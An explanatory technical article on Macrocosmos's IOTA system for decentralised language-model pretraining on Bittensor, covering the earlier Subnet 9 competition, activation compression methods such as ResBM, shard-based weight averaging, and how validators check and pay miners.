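# IOTA: Macrocosmos's system for training one language model across many paid participants

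## The competition that IOTA replaced

IOTA (Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture) is a system for training one large language model on many machines that belong to different people and connect over the internet. The company Macrocosmos runs it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for machine-learning work. In June 2025, IOTA replaced a competition in which every participant trained a whole model alone, and much of its design addresses that competition's problems.

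Both systems do pretraining, the first and most expensive stage in making a language model. The model starts with random weights (adjustable numbers) and learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by today's standards, took Meta 1.46 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a figure quoted in *LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024), the white paper on the old competition.

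### What Bittensor pays for

Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and its own rules for judging the work. Miners do the work and validators score it. The blockchain issues new tokens, called TAO. It issued one every 12 seconds at first, and the rate halves in steps as the total approaches a cap of 21 million, according to *Emissions*, a page of Bittensor's documentation. Each subnet pays out its share, known as its emissions, about every 72 minutes. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) gives the split as 41% to miners, 41% to validators and the people who back them with tokens, and 18% to the subnet's owner.

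Bittensor weights validators' scores by stake, the tokens backing each validator, and trims scores that fall far from the weighted median. Lui and Sun studied records up to February 2025 and found that in the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. A few large holders can therefore decide which work is scored as good.

Macrocosmos runs Subnet 9, the subnet for pretraining. Its founders, Will Squires and Steffen Cruz, both came from the OpenTensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. Kassab and Bloomberg (2024), in *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets*, put the team at 25 people. (They were choosing how a Bittensor validator should allocate emissions, so they were outsiders to the company but not to the network.)

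### Two ways to share the training

Machines training one model together can divide either the text or the model. Under data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model and works through different text. The machines then exchange their proposed changes to the weights and average them. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), the technical primer that introduced the system, cites methods that compress these exchanges nearly 800 times with no measurable loss of accuracy. A slow machine does little harm because each machine can process its own text independently.

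The problem is memory, because a machine has to store the weights, the gradients (the direction in which each weight should move) and the optimiser's running statistics. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes before it processes any text. Nvidia's A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes. Participants trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, this way on Bittensor's Subnet 3, and each of them needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B*, an account of a later IOTA run, that the eight chips cost about $50 an hour.

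Pipeline parallelism splits up the model instead. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, computes its part, and passes the results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. After the last machine calculates the prediction error, gradients travel back along the same route. This allows the model to be much larger than any one participant could hold. But data has to cross the network for every batch of text, and a single slow or missing machine can stall all the others. IOTA combines both methods, while the old competition used neither because its miners did not train together.

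### How the competition chose a winner

The competition began in November 2023. Miners could train on any data and any hardware, within limits on the model's size and architecture. The size limit rose from 186 million parameters to 700 million and then to about 7 billion, and from August 2024 several sizes ran side by side. When miners thought they had a winning model, they uploaded its weights to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model on the blockchain to establish who had published it and when.

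Validators then downloaded the models and tested them all on the same text, a fresh random sample from FineWeb Edu, a very large collection of educational web pages. The sample had to be random because miners could read the validators' code and would have memorised a fixed test. Before this test, validators quickly checked each model's output on two batches of text. If the output was repetitive, they gave the model an infinite loss, so it could not win.

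For the rest, validators computed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

L = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | xₜ))

Here T is the number of predictions, xₜ is the preceding text and yₜ is the true next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

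Validators compared every pair of models on every batch, and the older model had an advantage. It won the batch whenever (1 − ε) times its own perplexity was below the newcomer's, with the threshold ε (epsilon) set at 0.5%. Against a leader with a perplexity of 8.593, a newcomer had to get below about 8.550. Without this margin, anyone could have downloaded the leading model, changed a few weights slightly and collected the prize. The margin shut out copies completely, but a genuine improvement of 0.4%, spread evenly across the text, would also have lost every batch.

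A model's win rate R was the fraction of its comparisons that it won. Validators turned win rates into shares of the reward with a softmax, which makes each share proportional to exp(R/T). T is now a "temperature", set at 0.01, which is low enough to magnify small differences. Suppose two models compete over 200 batches and one wins 105 to 95. Their win rates are 0.525 and 0.475, a gap of 0.05. Dividing the gap by 0.01 gives 5, so the leader's share is e⁵, or about 148, times the other's, which is roughly 99.3% of the reward. Macrocosmos and colleagues write that this temperature gives the best model 96%, but the share depends on the gap. With two models, 96% corresponds to a gap of about 0.032, and a tie would split the reward evenly. A moving average then smoothed the shares over time.

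The single prize was deliberate. Macrocosmos and colleagues argued that people mostly want the best model available, so the second best is worth little. They also thought a single prize would discourage collusion, because nobody gains by entering many models when only one can win. They wanted a small group of committed miners. In December 2024, Kassab and Bloomberg counted six on the whole subnet and blamed the high upfront cost and uncertain reward.

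### How good the models were

By August 2024 miners had earned an estimated $5 million in total. The table compares the best models they had produced with outside ones, using the perplexities in the white paper (lower is better).

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.5 |
| Best 700M model on Subnet 9 | 769M | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
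| Phi-2 | 2.8B | 9.79 | 15.19 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.9B | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Best 7B model on Subnet 9 | 6.9B | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2B | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

The smaller model beat GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had released in 2019, on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on Falcon RefinedWeb, the dataset validators were using for scoring at the time, where its perplexity was 35% lower, compared with 19% and 22% lower on the other two. Macrocosmos and colleagues add that the model came close to Microsoft's Phi-2, which is nearly four times its size, but this is true only on RefinedWeb, as Phi-2 was well ahead on the other two datasets.

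The 7B model beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb Edu, which by then had become the scoring dataset. It lost on WikiText-103 and on RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb is perhaps an unfair test, since Falcon's developers had built that dataset to train Falcon, but WikiText-103 favours neither side in any obvious way, and Falcon won there as well. Mistral 7B was ahead of both everywhere. Yet the white paper's conclusion has the subnet's models matching Falcon-7B "across every benchmark test that was used", which its own results contradict. (Perplexity per token also depends on how finely a model chops up its text, and the white paper's formula makes no correction for that, so small gaps between different model families mean little.)

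The numbers show that miners got good at whatever the validators measured. Macrocosmos and colleagues knew this could happen, and wrote that miners had no incentive to train on anything beyond the scoring dataset. The company later moved to several datasets. Its documentation page *Subnet 9* calls the change a success but gives no figures. At the end of 2024, Kassab and Bloomberg still saw a significant gap on popular benchmarks between the models from Bittensor's competitions and the leading models. They attributed much of the gap to too little work on fine-tuning and choosing training data.

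Gradients (2025), another Bittensor subnet, got a more favourable result when its miners fine-tuned both a 3B model from Subnet 9 and Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size. After several rounds the two models performed almost equally, with final test losses of 0.67 and 0.70 on one set of instructions and 0.94 and 0.98 on the other. This suggests the Subnet 9 model was a usable starting point, but two narrow tasks are too little evidence to tell whether it had learned as much as Llama in general.

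Quinque and colleagues write that Subnet 9's miners developed models of up to 14 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, and they cite the white paper. The white paper has no results for 14B models; a footnote leaves them to future work because that competition had not yet opened. It opened on 27 August 2024 with 42% of the reward pool, according to a Macrocosmos progress report, the *September 12, 2024 Report* (2024), which lists five miners in the competition but no scores. That November, a miner called deepnet111 uploaded *sn9-14b-005* to Hugging Face, also without scores. No measurement supports the 14B part of the claim, and even if a 14B model did beat Falcon-7B, that would not prove much because it is twice the size.

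### Why Macrocosmos gave it up

Quinque and colleagues name two faults in the old design. The simpler one is that every miner had to fit an entire model on their own hardware. By the rule of thumb above, training a 14B model takes about 224 gigabytes of memory, which already requires several data-centre chips, and the requirement grows with model size. The competition therefore could not produce a model larger than its best-equipped miner could train.

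The other fault is that the leader has a reason to hoard improvements. A leader who already collects nearly the whole reward earns nothing extra by publishing a better model, and publishing helps rivals, who can download the new model and start from it. It makes more sense to keep improving the model in private and release the next version only when someone threatens to take the lead. Macrocosmos and colleagues describe this as the ideal strategy for a miner. At first they seem unconcerned, because two miners who both do it push each other to publish and the published models improve quickly, but a page later they call it a design flaw.

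Their remedy was to let epsilon shrink over time, so that an unchanged leading model became steadily easier to beat. They also opened a second 7B competition with epsilon at only 0.1%, to test which threshold worked better. By mid-September 2024, Macrocosmos had switched on the shrinking threshold and closed the extra competition. The primer still lists hoarding as a core problem the following year, which suggests the remedy fell short, although neither paper measures how much hoarding occurred.

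Macrocosmos also objected to the old design's waste. *Why IOTA is different* says that everything except the best miner's work was thrown away at each step, so that "most work is lost". This is only partly right, because the rules encouraged what the company called rebasing, in which anyone could take a better model, once it was public, as the starting point for further training. Each winner's work therefore carried over into the next winner's. The competition did lose the work that other miners were doing at the same time, because nothing merged their improvements with the leader's. Those miners also went unpaid, which was probably a more serious problem than the waste for anyone deciding whether to take part.

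Miners could sabotage rebasing, too. Macrocosmos and colleagues describe two tricks that barely change a model's predictions but ruin any further training. In one, a miner shrinks the weights just before a normalisation layer until training can no longer change them. The layer rescales its input, so the predictions stay almost the same. In the other, the miner greatly increases weights attached to neurons that rarely fire. The model runs normally until someone resumes training, and then enormous gradients wreck it. The company monitored for such models but doesn't say how many it caught.

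Subnet 3 now provides some evidence of how much a contest with rebasing can achieve. Const, a co-author of the white paper, rebuilt it as this kind of competition in 2026 after the team behind Covenant-72B left, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*. Miners there train from the current leader, and a challenger takes over only if its loss is reliably lower on the same text. The first contest, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, ran for 70 days, and 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks. Covenant-72B, which is eight times larger and was trained collaboratively, averaged 57.6%.

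The comparison is flawed because better training data or leaked benchmark questions could account for much of the lead. Miners picked their own training data, and the published description doesn't name the contest's 12 evaluation datasets or state whether anyone checked the training text for benchmark questions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a winner-takes-all contest wastes most of its effort. It doesn't address the memory problem, since every miner in that contest needed hardware for the whole model.

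Macrocosmos seems to have been concerned about memory from early on. The roadmap in the 2024 white paper already included a move to miners collaborating on one model, and mentions experiments under way on a subnet "that isn't limited by the capabilities of the best individual miner". That December, Kassab and Bloomberg also leaned towards collaboration. They expected collaborative networks to reach larger models and pay participants more predictably, but thought competitions were more likely to produce research breakthroughs because miners could try anything they liked. Miners lost that freedom under IOTA, which pays them for work that validators check by repeating the same computation. This check only works if everyone follows the same training procedure, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that miners cannot, for now, change the training algorithm.

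## Splitting the model and compressing what the machines send

IOTA splits the model into stages of consecutive layers and assigns each stage to several miners. Macrocosmos often calls a stage a "layer", although it usually contains more than one. When a miner registers, Macrocosmos's central service, the orchestrator, assigns it a stage. The miner then waits for the next full synchronisation, when it copies the current weights and optimiser state from other miners on the same stage.

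### One batch, from text to gradient

Suppose the model has three stages. A first-stage miner splits some text into tokens, runs them through its layers and uploads the resulting activations to an online storage bucket. A second-stage miner downloads them, applies its own layers and uploads the result. A third-stage miner applies the last layers and computes the loss.

The same miner then computes two sets of gradients, one for how its own weights should change and one for how the activations it received should have differed. It uploads the second set, which the second-stage miner uses to do the same for its own layers. This continues back to the first stage.

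In the 2025 design, all of this passed through a central hub. Quinque and colleagues preferred a hub to direct connections because it let the orchestrator see every exchange, which helped with checking work and enforcing the payment rules. But every activation had to cross the internet twice, once up to the bucket and once down. By June 2026 Macrocosmos had switched to direct transfer. Cruz writes that miners in the Orion-100B run sent activations straight to each other and kept computing while the data was in transit, but doesn't say when the switch happened. Miners on another Bittensor subnet, Subnet 1, contributed part of the routing algorithm through a competition that Macrocosmos runs.

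### Merging rarely, without waiting for everyone

Miners on the same stage process different text, so their copies of the weights drift apart and have to be merged. Conventional data parallelism synchronises after every step, which is far too often for home internet connections. IOTA follows DiLoCo, a 2023 method in which each worker makes many updates on its own between merges. Orion-100B used about 10 updates between merges. Cruz chose such a low number for stability, and writes that DiLoCo-based training is stable with up to 500.

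DiLoCo only reduces the traffic between miners on the same stage, not the activations and gradients that pass between stages.

Because miners have different hardware, the orchestrator doesn't wait for all of them to finish the same number of batches. It sets a minimum, B_min, and calls for a merge once a certain fraction of miners have reached it. Only those miners upload their weights. The effective batch size counts only their work:

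B_eff = Σ Bₘ, summed over miners with Bₘ ≥ B_min

Here Bₘ is the number of batches that miner m has completed. Say four miners share a stage, B_min is 10, and the merge starts when three of them qualify. At that moment they have completed 16, 13, 10 and 7 batches. The effective batch size is 39 rather than 46, and the slowest miner's changes to the weights don't enter the merge. The text in those seven batches isn't entirely wasted, since miners on the other stages processed it too and can still learn from it. But a miner that is always this slow never improves its own stage, so B_min works as a minimum speed for hardware. (Quinque and colleagues sum over all miners in the network, which counts each batch once per stage. The result only resembles an ordinary batch size if the sum covers a single stage, as it does here.)

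### What IOTA took from SWARM

The idea of assigning several interchangeable machines to each stage comes from *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023). SWARM picks a new route for each small batch so that one slow or missing machine doesn't stall the rest. Its routing software tracks the total processing time each machine has used and sends the next batch to the machine with the lowest total, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a machine doesn't respond, the software bans it temporarily and sends the batch to another machine in the same stage.

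Every five minutes, one machine also moves from the least busy stage to the busiest and downloads the weights it needs. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of records of cloud machines joining and leaving. Overall, the pipeline ran at 95.8% of its best possible speed with rebalancing and 82.7% without it. In the last hour, the figures were 89% and 45%.

IOTA adopted SWARM's random routes and tolerance for dropouts. The main difference is that SWARM has no central coordinator, while the primer describes an orchestrator that assigns stages and routes samples.

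### Why the activations have to shrink

Quinque and colleagues put typical internet connections at 50 to 200 megabits per second. InfiniBand, a common type of link between data-centre machines, carries 200 gigabits per second or more, or 1,000 to 4,000 times as much. The researchers nevertheless estimate that compressing activations by 100 to 300 times would be enough.

Part of the gap doesn't matter because machines can compute while they wait for data, and larger models do more computing for every byte they send. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples most of the arithmetic but only doubles the size of the activations. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, after a simplified case in which computation grows with the cube of the width and traffic with the square. On Nvidia V100 chips with a 500 Mbps link,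 they found that the chips were busy only 18% of the time with layers 768 numbers wide, but 82% of the time with layers 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, cut the 82% to 60%. Faster chips would finish the arithmetic sooner and spend more of their time waiting.

For smaller models, the traffic severely slows training. At two bytes per number, a text of 1,024 tokens in a model 4,096 numbers wide produces about 8 megabytes of activations at each stage boundary. Sending them over an 80 Mbps link takes 0.84 seconds, and sending the gradients back takes just as long.

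Activations are also harder to compress than the updates that data-parallel workers exchange. When many workers average their updates, their compression errors partly cancel out, but an error in an activation carries into every later stage.

### Why an ordinary bottleneck does harm

One way to shrink activations is to add a bottleneck, a small trained layer that squeezes each activation into fewer numbers before sending. Another layer on the receiving side expands it again. Ryabinin and colleagues tried this on a model with 253 million parameters, whose perplexity was 19.7 without compression. A single bottleneck that halved the data did no harm (19.5). Three such bottlenecks raised perplexity to 21.7, and three that cut the data to a quarter raised it to 28.9, a large increase for 4x compression when the target is 100x or more.

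Quinque and colleagues saw similar damage in their tests and attribute it mainly to the loss of the residual connections. Each layer in a transformer adds its result to its input, x + F(x), so the original x is carried through the model along with what each layer adds. This gives gradients a direct path back to the early layers, and without it they tend to shrink. An ordinary bottleneck forces the whole sum through the narrow layer, which cuts the direct path at every boundary.

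This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Ryabinin and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the largest number out of every four. It cuts the residual path in the same place, yet with three boundaries perplexity rose only to 21.3.

The primer's design modifies the transformer blocks on both sides of a boundary so that part of the residual can pass straight through. Quinque and colleagues report 128x compression. For each token, the original model sends 2,048 numbers of 4 bytes (8,192 bytes), while the compressed one sends 32 numbers of 2 bytes (64 bytes). The bottleneck accounts for a factor of 64, and storing each number in half the space accounts for the other factor of 2. Since training with 2-byte numbers is already common, 64x is the fairer figure.

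Quinque and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three bottlenecks, trained on up to 400 million tokens, and found no significant loss in convergence (how quickly the model's error falls). Going from 32x to 128x compression made convergence only slightly worse, which supports their view that the smaller size isn't the main problem. But the test covered little more than 1% of a normal training run, which by a common rule of thumb would use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 30 billion for this model. They wanted to repeat the test with up to 100 billion tokens.

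### ResBM

Macrocosmos published a fuller design, the Residual Bottleneck Model, in April 2026. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) again reports 128x compression, but this time the numbers have the same precision before and after, with 4,096 two-byte numbers reduced to 32 two-byte numbers. The primer's counting method would give 256x.

Leaving out some details, the design comes down to two equations, one for each side of the boundary:

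b = x·P + E(F(x))

y = b·Pᵀ + A(D(b))

On the sending machine, x is the activation after the last attention layer (the part of a transformer block that combines information from different tokens), and F is the feed-forward layer that follows it. The encoder E, two linear layers with a nonlinear step between them, then shrinks the result from 4,096 numbers to 32. The machine sends only this compressed result, b, over the network. On the receiving machine, the decoder D expands b back to full width, and the next attention layer, A, processes it.

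The terms with P form the identity path, which replaces the ordinary residual connection. P is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying x by P keeps only the first 32 of its 4,096 numbers, and multiplying by Pᵀ puts those 32 back in place and fills the rest with zeros. These 32 numbers therefore have an unbroken path through the whole model, and gradients can return along it. Aboudib and colleagues describe them as the "most expressed" dimensions, but the formula always keeps the first 32, so the model has to learn to put important information there.

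The main test used a model with about 2 billion parameters and seven bottlenecks. The bottlenecks added 3.3% to the model's size. After training on 26 billion tokens of web text, the uncompressed model had a perplexity of 21.75, and the compressed models had 21.60 at 100x and 21.77 at 128x. This test was far more thorough than the primer's, covering about 65% of the training that the rule of thumb recommends, but it ran on a single chip, so it measured only how well the model learned.

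Aboudib and colleagues measured speed separately, on eight Nvidia A10G chips, each holding one transformer block. The table also shows the training loss after 12 hours (lower is better). AdamW and Muon are optimisers, which are rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

| Model | Link | Tokens per second | Loss after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, AdamW | 10 Gbps | 7,530 | 3.86 |
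| Uncompressed, AdamW | 80 Mbps | 609 | 5.28 |
| ResBM 100x, AdamW | 80 Mbps | 7,681 | 4.10 |
| ResBM 100x, Muon | 80 Mbps | 6,795 | 4.03 |
| ResBM 128x, AdamW | 80 Mbps | 7,837 | 4.05 |
| ResBM 128x, Muon | 80 Mbps | 6,795 | 3.98 |

The gain in speed is convincing. Each step processed 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, so without compression every link had to carry about 268 megabytes of activations and gradients per step. At 80 Mbps that takes 26.8 seconds, or 610 tokens per second, almost exactly what Aboudib and colleagues measured. With compression, the network barely slowed training, and the AdamW versions even ran faster than the model on the 10 Gbps link. On these fairly slow chips, though, compression made almost no difference at 800 Mbps or above.

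### Does the compression cost anything?

Aboudib and colleagues claim "no degradation in convergence rate" from compression, and the perplexities after 26 billion tokens seem to support this. But they trained the compressed models with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW. AdamW is the usual choice and adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon is newer and spreads each update evenly across many directions in a weight matrix. Their appendix shows that Muon also trains the uncompressed model faster than AdamW does, so the better optimiser could be offsetting a slowdown caused by compression.

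The paper defends its AdamW baseline on the grounds that earlier work used it and that AdamW produces the redundancy that compression exploits. That baseline makes sense for comparing compression methods with each other. But deciding whether to compress at all requires a comparison with the best uncompressed training, and the paper gives no perplexity for an uncompressed Muon model after 26 billion tokens.

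The 12-hour runs do allow a comparison with the same optimiser. With AdamW, the compressed models ended at losses of 4.05 and 4.10, against 3.86 for the baseline, even though they had processed slightly more text. Their perplexity was 21% to 27% worse. The Muon runs came closer, at 3.98 and 4.03, but were still behind. The 128x models did better than the 100x models with both optimisers, which suggests that differences of 0.05 are noise, but the gap to the baseline is two to five times that size.

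Twelve hours of training covers only about 325 million tokens, which is early in training. Aboudib and colleagues observe that the uncompressed model is ahead at first and the compressed ones catch up later. This may well be true, but their 26-billion-token runs show it only for compressed models trained with the better optimiser.

They have a possible explanation for why Muon helps, which they call preliminary. At the first bottleneck, the model trained with Muon effectively used about 20 of the 32 available dimensions, compared with 10 for AdamW, and later layers can't recover information lost there. Averaged over all seven bottlenecks, the two were nearly equal (14.0 for Muon and 13.2 for AdamW), so the explanation rests mostly on one layer in one pair of runs.

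### The rival method

The main competitor is Subspace Networks (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at the company Pluralis Research, which Macrocosmos calls Subspace Models. It restricts the layers' outputs to the same small set of directions, 40 out of 4,096 in most of the paper's tests. The sum of those outputs then lies in the same directions, so 40 numbers describe it exactly. The main exception is the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, which need the full width. Every machine therefore stores a fixed copy of the embedding table. The sender subtracts the relevant entries, and the receiver adds them back.

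The transmission is lossless, and Ramasinghe and colleagues found that the restriction didn't make the model learn less. A model with 640 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 12.53 with the method and 12.61 without. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model across four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, over links as slow as 60 Mbps, and matched the speed of machines in a single region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower. The drawback is complexity, because the method needs a modified version of AdamW and a separate procedure to adjust the shared directions every 500 steps.

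Aboudib and colleagues report that ResBM beats Subspace Networks at both 100x and 128x compression when the optimiser is the same. No official code for Subspace Networks was available, so they wrote their own version, which could easily have missed something that matters.

Their result has some support from outside both companies. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, using Muon both with and without compression. Subspace Networks raised the loss by 8% to 15% at only 4x to 8x compression. For the largest model, split into four stages, the loss rose from 2.68 to 3.05, which raised perplexity from about 15 to 21.

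This result also needs some caution, because Janson and colleagues were promoting their own method and kept the learning rates of the uncompressed models instead of tuning them for each type of compression. Ramasinghe and colleagues had also designed Subspace Networks around AdamW. Janson and colleagues did try an AdamW version, which did even worse, but they compared it with an uncompressed Muon model, so that test has the reverse of the flaw in *ResBM*. Still, two teams have now failed to find the lossless compression that Pluralis reported.

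Janson and colleagues didn't test ResBM, but their results give some reason to doubt that it can compress by 128x without raising the loss. Their method learns a separate set of directions for each boundary, and even at 8x it raised the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by 1.4% to 2%. It also has to keep those directions at right angles to each other. When they removed that constraint in a smaller model and let Muon train the compression layer freely, the loss was 3.21, worse than the 3.17 with fixed random directions. ResBM's encoder and decoder train freely in much the same way, although its nonlinear layers and identity path could make up for that.

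## Merging the weights, checking the work and paying for it

When the orchestrator starts a merge, every miner on a stage holds a slightly different version of the same weights, and all of them need the average. Some miners may have dropped out by then, and others may be cheating. IOTA handles dropouts and cheating with a variant of butterfly all-reduce, in which the miners divide the averaging among themselves. Two miners average each piece of the weights, so their results should match.

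### Two miners for every piece

In the simplest version, N miners split the weights into N sections. Each miner downloads every other miner's copy of one section, averages the copies and uploads the result. Nobody checks the averages, and if a miner drops out, its section is lost.

Quinque and colleagues instead create one piece, or shard, for every possible pair of miners. Three miners, numbered 0, 1 and 2, form three pairs. A random draw might give shard 0 to miners 1 and 2, shard 1 to miners 0 and 2, and shard 2 to miners 0 and 1. Every miner uploads all its weights, downloads everyone's copies of its two shards, averages them and uploads the results. Finally, it downloads the complete merged weights. (Quinque and colleagues specify a geometric mean, which doesn't work for negative weights, so they presumably mean an ordinary average.)

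In general there are N(N − 1)/2 shards, and each miner handles N − 1 of them, which together make up 2/N of the weights. If W is the size of the stage's weights, downloading N copies of those shards comes to 2W, and uploading the merged versions comes to 2W/N. With the full upload at the start and the full download at the end, each miner transfers

4W + 2W/N

That is 4.67W for three miners and 4.04W for 50, so each miner's traffic doesn't grow as more join. By the same count, the simplest version would need 3W + W/N, so the second opinion adds about a third to the traffic. The total is still a lot of data for a home connection. For a stage with a billion two-byte weights and 50 miners, each miner would transfer about 8 gigabytes, which takes around 11 minutes at 100 Mbps.

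The merge loses a shard only if both of its miners fail. With 50 miners and 5 failures, that is 10 of 1,225 shards, or 0.8%, whereas the simplest version would lose 10%. The formula Quinque and colleagues print for the share of valid shards actually gives the share lost, which is k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)) when k of N miners fail. They expect training to continue normally with about 90% of the weights merged, and conclude that a stage can tolerate failure rates up to 35%. At that rate, though, it would lose about 12% of its shards, slightly more than the 10% they allow for.

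### Finding the cheat

When two miners return different averages for the same shard, at least one of them is wrong. That disagreement alone doesn't show which, but comparing several shards does. If miner 2 in the example sends false averages, the averages for shards 0 and 1 disagree, while those for shard 2 match. Miner 2 has then disagreed with both of its partners, and the other two miners have each disagreed only with miner 2.

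Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 50 miners, 10 of them dishonest. An honest miner agrees with the 39 other honest miners and disagrees with the 10 dishonest ones, while a dishonest miner disagrees with at least 40, so its row stands out. The method works only while honest miners are in the majority.

They also argue that miners can't collude, because each one knows only its own shards. But two miners could compare their lists, find the one shard they share, and submit the same false average for it. One person running several machines on the same stage could do this alone. Ten colluders among 50 miners could falsify 45 shards this way, or 3.7% of the weights, and the grid would show them agreeing.

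The bigger gap is that the comparison covers only the averaging. If a miner uploads bad weights, the others will still average them in correctly. Quinque and colleagues mention outlier-resistant averaging as a possible extension, but IOTA still needs some way to check the training.

### Rerunning a miner's work

Under the original rule, a validator picked a miner at random, without telling it, and copied its weights and optimiser state at a full synchronisation. The validator then repeated the miner's forward and backward passes and compared the results using cosine similarity, which scores two lists of numbers 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The measure ignores size, so doubling every activation would not change the score. According to Macrocosmos' *Validating*, the validator also carried out the merge locally and compared the resulting weights and optimiser state with the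 miner's upload.

A miner that passed received a score equal to the number of backward passes it had completed in that interval. Scores expired after a fixed time, γ (gamma). The miner's pay was proportional to

I = Σ Sₙ, summed over checks n no older than γ

where Sₙ is the score from check n. Suppose γ is 10 hours and a miner earned 120 points three hours ago, 90 points eight hours ago and 150 points twelve hours ago. Its total is 210, because the last score has expired.

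Longer training phases mean fewer merges and less traffic, but validators must repeat more work for each miner, and one check could take up to an hour. Quinque and colleagues estimate that a miner holds γ/Tₛ scores at any time, where Tₛ is the time between full synchronisations, but this assumes that every miner gets a score after every phase. With ten validators, 100 miners, one-hour phases and a γ of 10 hours, the average would be only one score per miner. Since validators choose miners at random, over a third of the miners would have no score and would earn nothing.

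Raising γ makes pay steadier, but it also lets bad miners stay longer and delays feedback for everyone. Quinque and colleagues concluded from their simulations that IOTA would probably have to synchronise several times an hour to keep γ below 10 hours. The design also allowed for lighter merges of heavily compressed weights between full synchronisations. The first release left these out so that each validator could check as many miners as possible.

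The rule protects the pay better than it protects the model. A miner that faked half of its intervals would collect about half the pay, so it would gain little, but its false activations would already have gone into everyone else's training. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from Macrocosmos's compression rival Pluralis, similarly objects to random checks because some attacks do serious damage within a few training steps. Repeating all the work would catch these attacks but use half of the computing power. The paper proposes placing trusted verifiers between the stages to look for activations and gradients that depart from recent averages.

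### CLASP

Macrocosmos had its own plan for checking miners without repeating their work, called CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways). The orchestrator records each sample's random route through the stages and its final loss. A bad miner should raise the loss of every sample it handles. Quinque and colleagues compare the method to Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each member adds to a team on average, but their actual formula is just the average loss of the samples a miner took part in:

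ℓ̄ᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) · Σ ℓₖ, summed over the samples k in Sᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the set of samples that passed through miner i, and ℓₖ is the loss of sample k. Suppose there are five stages with five miners each, and one miner is bad. The normal loss is 4.5, and the bad miner raises it by 10%, to 4.95.

| Miner | Samples that also passed through the bad miner | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The bad miner | 100% | 4.95 |
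| Honest, same stage | 0% | 4.50 |
| Honest, another stage | 20% | 4.59 |

Honest miners on the bad miner's stage look better than everyone else because none of their samples reach the bad miner, which makes it easier to spot. If the loss of a single batch typically varies by 0.2, a hundred batches are more than enough to reveal a gap this large. If a miner raised the loss by only 0.5%, its average loss would be just 0.018 higher than that of miners on other stages, and detecting that reliably would take a couple of thousand batches.

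The evidence for CLASP is a toy simulation with these same numbers of stages and miners. Quinque and colleagues drew losses at random instead of training a model, and added 10% whenever a route included a bad miner. They expect real saboteurs to do much more damage. The simulation assumes that bad miners raise the loss, so it can only show that averaging would find them if they do.

CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are accurate and that miners on different stages don't coordinate. A last-stage miner computes the losses and could lie about them. Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having miners submit the model's highest-scoring predictions so that validators can recalculate the loss, though the result wouldn't be exact when the correct token isn't among those predictions. They justify the second assumption by noting that each miner sees only its neighbours' activations.

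Even without coordination, a miner that knew who had sent each sample could frame another miner. In the example, the bad miner could spoil only the samples from one miner on the previous stage. Those would be a fifth of its own samples and a fifth of its victim's, so both would average 4.59, and the formula couldn't be used to identify the bad one.

Quinque and colleagues left CLASP out of the first release, although their summary describes validators as already using it to audit rewards. Macrocosmos promised in *Validating* to add it "soon". *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, Macrocosmos's account of the rules as of August 2026, doesn't mention CLASP, so it apparently hasn't become part of the pay system.

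### The rules in 2026

Under the 2026 rules, which also don't mention reruns, validators use several statistical checks to score the activations from each miner's forward passes. They check whether the output stays coherent from one step to the next, agrees with that of other miners on the same stage, and has the strength and structure of real training. They also look for repetition and other signs of faked work. Macrocosmos adds up the scores over about a day. The exact thresholds are in the code and can change from run to run.

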